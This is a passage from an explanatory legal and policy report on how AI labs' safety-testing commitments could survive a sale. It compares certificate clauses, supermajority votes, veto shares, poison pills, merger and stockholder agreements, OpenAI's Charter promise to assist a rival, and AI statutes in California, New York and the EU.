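Investors could still influence safety decisions without overriding anyone. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests they ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Google can make some of its funding depend on such targets, so delaying a model for safety tests could cost Anthropic financing as well as sales.

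For now, Anthropic has the money to absorb a delay. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the flotation and a private share sale, and $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, so it will probably need to earn or raise much more. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their non-voting shares don't, although there is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

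## Which terms could make a safety commitment survive a sale?

A safety commitment is likely to survive a sale only if someone outside the buyer's control can enforce it and the buyer can't remove it with the votes it has bought. Most promises don't meet both conditions, but a statute or a special share held by an independent body can.

The earlier example shows how each term would work. A lab with 100 million shares has two bids, one at $60 a share with a promise to keep testing and one at $66 without that promise.

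### A specific limit in the certificate

A purpose such as "developing AI responsibly" would not stop the $66 bidder, because its new directors could say that releasing models quickly was responsible. A specific limit would leave them less room to reinterpret it, and Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a company put express limits on its business in its certificate of incorporation. Under section 102, a clause in the certificate can also depend on a decision by an outside person or body, if the certificate explains clearly how that decision takes effect. A lab could therefore bar itself from releasing a model until a named evaluator certified it, and the evaluator could update the tests without a shareholder vote.

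A specific limit is also easier to enforce. Section 124 of the Delaware Code lets a stockholder ask a court to stop the company from acting beyond its powers, and the state's attorney general can sue to stop unauthorised business. The section sets no minimum shareholding, so a researcher with one share could sue. But Delaware's courts don't appear to have applied the section to a safety limit.

The limit's main weakness is that a bidder who buys all the shares can delete it, like any other ordinary clause in the certificate. Van den Hoek found that the mission statement in Ben & Jerry's articles did little to protect the company in its conflict with Unilever.

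### Higher votes for mergers and amendments

A lab can require a two-thirds vote to remove the safety-testing clause from its certificate of incorporation. Section 242 of the Delaware Code then prevents a simple majority from deleting the two-thirds requirement. But the requirement has to be worded to cover every way of replacing the certificate.

The advertising technology company Trade Desk required a two-thirds vote to amend or repeal parts of its certificate of incorporation. In 2024 its board proposed converting it to a Nevada corporation with a different certificate. The chief executive held about 49% of the votes, so a simple majority was almost guaranteed, and a shareholder sued to require two-thirds. Fioravanti (2024), in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, ruled for the company, holding that conversion is a separate legal procedure from amending a certificate, even if the practical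 effect is similar. No one appealed, and Trade Desk moved to Nevada, according to Morris James.

Lawyers have known how to avoid this problem since 1998, when the Delaware Supreme Court in Avatex let preferred stockholders vote on a merger because their certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, "or otherwise" alone had not been enough. Fioravanti explains that for companies formed before August 2022, the statute automatically extends restrictions on mergers to conversions. A newer lab should therefore mention conversions explicitly.

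Even a well-written voting rule can't stop a buyer that enough shareholders support. The $66 bidder would need the support of the holders of about 67 million shares, who would get $6 a share more than from the other bid. The rule helps only if people who care about testing hold more than a third of the votes and refuse to sell.

### A special share with a veto

A lab can help protect a safety commitment in a sale by issuing an independent nonprofit a single share that carries a veto. Section 151 of the Delaware Code allows a class of stock to have special voting powers. The veto must be a right of the share itself. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to give one class a separate vote on charter amendments because they did not change a special right of that class.

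A clause in the certificate might read:

> The corporation has no power to release, transfer or license a Covered Model until the Evaluator certifies that the model has passed the Required Tests. Without written consent from the holder of the Class S share, the corporation may not (a) change this article or cancel the Class S share, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise; or (b) merge, convert or sell substantially all its assets, unless the company that will own its models first adopts this article and issues an equivalent share to the same holder.

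The certificate would also have to define the capitalised terms, say how to replace the evaluator, and bar the nonprofit from selling its share. The $66 bidder could try several ways around the clause:

| What the bidder tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Buys every ordinary share and replaces the board | The limit remains, and the nonprofit can sue if the new board ignores it |
| Merges the lab into another company | The nonprofit must consent, or the other company must adopt the clause |
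| Converts the lab into a Nevada corporation | The nonprofit must consent, or the Nevada corporation must adopt the clause |
| Buys or licenses an untested model | The lab has no power to agree |
| Hires the researchers to build a new model elsewhere | The clause doesn't apply |
| Persuades the nonprofit to consent | The clause no longer protects anyone |

The clause could also change which bid is higher. Suppose the $66 bidder expects to gain $8 a share by skipping the tests. If it can't remove the clause, the lab is worth only $58 a share to that bidder, and the $60 bid is higher. Even an ordinary lab's directors could then accept $60, because the $66 deal would need the nonprofit's consent. They should still ask for that consent, but the nonprofit could refuse.

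The lab should issue the share well before any bid. If the board created it during a takeover fight, a court would probably treat it as a defence and apply enhanced scrutiny.

The nonprofit could block a sale that would profit investors, so some would offer less for the lab's ordinary shares. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will voluntarily install guardians whom investors can't remove, and they warn regulators not to rely on companies to do so. A narrow veto should lower the share price less than a general power to protect the mission would. The legal scholar Patrick Corrigan, whose work van den Hoek discusses, recommends limiting such vetoes to major transactions and contracts that affect the company's purpose.

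But narrow vetoes may not cover new problems. Van den Hoek points out that nobody negotiating the Ben & Jerry's deal in 2000 could have foreseen the dispute over the West Bank two decades later. She therefore prefers giving trusted people lasting control over the board, as Anthropic did with its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Why a poison pill is only temporary

A poison pill could stop the $66 bidder from buying a large stake without the board's approval. Directors can adopt one within days, usually without a shareholder vote, and can cancel it just as quickly. It therefore protects the board's power to decide on a sale, but it would not protect the testing if the directors wanted to accept the $66.

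A board also can't force its successors to keep a poison pill. In Quickturn v. Shapiro (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a provision that would have barred a newly elected board from cancelling the pill for six months if the purpose was to sell to the bidder. The court said that any such limit on a board's basic powers must be in the certificate of incorporation.

### Promises in the merger agreement

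The lab's directors could ask the winning bidder to promise in the merger agreement that testing will continue. The promise binds the buyer at signing, but it may become useless after the deal closes, because the buyer then controls the lab and the lab's former shareholders usually lose any right to enforce it. Van den Hoek describes this as a buyer making a contract with itself. She adds that bidders may promise more than they intend to deliver because they know nobody will be able to hold them to it.

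A merger agreement could let an outsider sue to enforce a safety commitment, but such agreements usually rule that out. Legal 500's *Post-Crispo World* notes that Twitter's agreement with Elon Musk had a typical clause denying rights to anyone other than the parties, with a few exceptions. A lab would need to write its own exception, naming an independent nonprofit that could seek an injunction. At Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, the right to an injunction belonged to a company that Unilever controlled. The lab should also require the nonprofit's consent to any change in the commitment and set aside money for legal costs.

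Delaware's statute on merger agreements gives the lab another, weaker tool. Section 261, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets an agreement set penalties for a party that breaks it and appoint a representative for the stockholders. But a penalty paid to the lab after closing would only move money within the buyer's group, and a stockholders' representative doesn't act for the public.

The lab could instead make part of the price depend on testing. Suppose the $60 bidder agrees to pay former shareholders another $10 a share if it releases an untested model within five years. If it did, the shareholders would be owed $1 billion in total and would have reason to sue for it. But because they would profit from a breach, they would have no financial reason to prevent one. A buyer that expected to earn $3 billion from the release might pay the $1 billion and release the model anyway.

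This extra payment could also help the $60 bid compete on price. If there were a 20% chance that the buyer would have to pay, the right would be worth about $2 a share, before any discount for delay. That would bring the bid's value to $62, still less than $66. An ordinary lab's board would need another reason to prefer this bid, such as a much better chance of closing.

### Stockholder agreements after Moelis

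A lab can also make a binding promise to one of its stockholders. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company gave its founder, Ken Moelis, the right to approve many of its important decisions. According to Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a pension fund that owned shares argued that this left the board unable to manage the company. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery agreed and struck down many of the terms.

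Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation statute. According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the section took effect in August 2024 and applies to older agreements, but not to lawsuits already pending. The Moelis case therefore continued under the old law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the fund had waited nearly ten years to sue. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid.

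It did decide that they were voidable rather than void, so a challenger could lose the right to attack them by waiting too long. McGuireWoods explains that they were not void because the company could have put the same terms in its certificate, which put them within its powers.

Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a company promise a current or future stockholder that it won't take certain actions, or will first get approval from a named person or body. The company must receive something in return, but its board decides the minimum. A safety nonprofit could therefore buy a single share and sign an agreement requiring the nonprofit's approval before the lab releases an untested model. The lab would not need a shareholder vote to sign it.

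The agreement can't include anything that conflicts with the certificate or that Delaware law would forbid in a certificate. But a court can't reject a term merely because it restricts a decision that the statute normally leaves to the board.

If the lab broke the promise, the nonprofit could use any remedy the contract's governing law allowed, perhaps including an injunction. The agreement should say that it continues after a merger, because a cash deal would end the nonprofit's shareholding. It should also bar the lab from moving its models to a company that hasn't signed the agreement. Otherwise the buyer could move the models to its parent company and leave the lab with the contract.

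The nonprofit and the lab can end the agreement by mutual consent, so its strength depends on the nonprofit's independence. The statute also doesn't excuse directors from their fiduciary duties. Fioravanti notes that Delaware judges ask first whether the law authorises directors' actions and then whether those actions are fair. Directors who signed such an agreement during a bidding contest, mainly to defeat the $66 offer, would face much more legal risk than directors who signed it years earlier.

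### Omnicare and the right to back out

Suppose an ordinary lab's board signs with the $60 bidder before the $66 offer arrives. The merger agreement will normally have a fiduciary out, a clause that lets the directors withdraw their support or end the deal if their duties require it. The directors would probably have to use it. If the lab owed the first bidder a typical termination fee of 3%, or $180 million, the higher offer would still be worth about $64.20 a share after the fee.

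The board can't safely avoid this by leaving out the clause that lets directors end the deal for a better one. In 2002 NCS Healthcare, a struggling pharmacy services company, agreed to merge with Genesis Health Ventures. The agreement had no such clause. NCS had to hold a shareholder vote even if its directors changed their minds, and two shareholders who together held most of the votes had agreed to vote yes. Another company, Omnicare, then offered more than twice as much.

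In Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3–2 that these terms were unenforceable. The majority held that a board can't guarantee a merger and leave itself no way to respond to a better offer. The dissenting judges thought NCS's directors had reasonably accepted the only firm deal available to a nearly insolvent company.

Later rulings left a way around Omnicare. If holders of a majority of the votes approve a merger in writing soon after the board signs it, the shareholder vote is over before another bidder can appear. In a 2011 case about the car auction company OPENLANE, the Court of Chancery refused to block a deal that shareholders had approved this way the day after signing. A lab whose founders hold most of the votes could use this method to complete a sale, whether or not the buyer is careful about safety.

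The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could decide that the $66 offer wasn't better and stay with the first bidder. But Omnicare probably still requires them to keep the power to make that decision.

### Could OpenAI keep its promise to help a rival?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes a much more drastic commitment than testing. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to separate agreements.

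The promise has little direct legal force. The Charter is a public statement, so rivals have no contract to enforce, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values. Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists the promise among the commitments that survived the October 2025 restructuring. However, the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires OpenAI's business to publish the Charter, which is a weaker duty than carrying it out. An attorney general could still cite the Charter as evidence of what OpenAI's mission requires.

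OpenAI seems to be moving away from the idea of stepping aside for a rival. Its new principles, published in April 2026, don't mention it, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and proposed shared safety standards for labs.

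Corporate law would probably let OpenAI's directors keep the promise if they wanted to. An ordinary company's board would struggle to justify giving valuable research to a competitor for nothing. But OpenAI's directors can't consider investors' losses when deciding safety and security issues, so they could withdraw the company from a race to build AGI if they thought the race was too dangerous. Handing over material assets would also need the OpenAI Foundation's approval. The Foundation is a charity, so its directors would have to explain why a gift to a rival served the public rather than the rival's owners.

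Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle. American law treats an agreement between competitors that one of them will leave the market as one of the most serious antitrust violations, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The risk comes mainly from the agreements that the Charter proposes, because OpenAI could legally decide by itself to publish its safety research and stop training larger models. It could also merge with the rival, but competition regulators could block the merger.

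The labs are already worried about antitrust law. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Without that help, directors who tried to honour the Charter's promise could break the law.

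### Laws that apply to any owner

A statute overrides directors' duties to shareholders, as the Massey case confirmed, and no buyer can waive it. If a law required the tests, the $66 bidder would have to run them too, so its higher offer could not depend on skipping them.

Three laws now cover the largest AI developers, though none of them sets a detailed list of tests that a model must pass before release:

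| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

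California's SB 53 requires a lab to follow its published safety framework. The framework must explain how the lab identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. Only California's attorney general can sue for fines, but the law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 lets a lab weaken its framework, so it would not hold the $66 bidder to the tests promised before the sale. But a sale can bring a small lab under these rules for the first time. They apply to developers whose models take the most computing power to train and whose annual revenue, including a parent company's, is more than $500 million.

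New York's **RAISE Act**, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have bound a buyer whatever its own framework allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. It still requires developers to follow their frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

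Obligations under the **EU AI Act** depend less on what a lab chooses to promise. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to write a safety framework and follow it. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements. If Meta bought a lab that had signed, it could abandon the code but would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

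The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. That power and the larger fines make the EU law the hardest of the three for a rich buyer to ignore. For a company with $400 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $12 billion, twice the price of the lab in the example. But the Act covers only models put on the EU market, so a buyer could release a model elsewhere first.

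Legislators can repeal these laws, and Congress could override the American ones. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Strine suggests making companies pay for the harm their AI causes, even if the victims can't prove carelessness. If a subsidiary couldn't afford the damages, its parent would have to pay. Buyers would then have a reason to value testing when they set their price. The $66 bidder might offer less if it expected to pay for accidents that the tests could have prevented.

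### Comparing the options

| Option | Who can enforce it? | How can someone remove it? | What does it cost investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific limit in the certificate | Stockholders and Delaware's attorney general | The board and a majority of the votes can delete it | Delayed or lost sales |
| Two-thirds vote | Stockholders | A buyer can acquire enough votes | A minority can block a profitable deal |
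| Special share with a veto | The share's holder | The holder can consent | A lower share price and possibly a lost takeover premium |
| Poison pill | The board | The current board or its successors can cancel it | A possible lost bid, though the board may win a higher price |
| Buyer's promise to the lab | The lab, which the buyer controls after closing | The buyer can ignore it | Little, because it rarely binds the buyer |
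| Buyer's promise that an outsider can enforce | The named outsider | The outsider can agree to end it, or it can expire | A lower price from buyers who dislike the promise |
| Stockholder agreement under section 122(18) | The stockholder who signed it | Both sides can end it, or a court can refuse to enforce it | Less freedom for the company and possible damages |
| OpenAI's promise to help a rival | Probably nobody directly | OpenAI can change its policy, though California requires it to publish the Charter | Potentially most of the company's value if OpenAI keeps it |
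| Statute | An attorney general or the European Commission | Legislators can repeal it, or a court can strike it down | Compliance costs, which competitors also pay |
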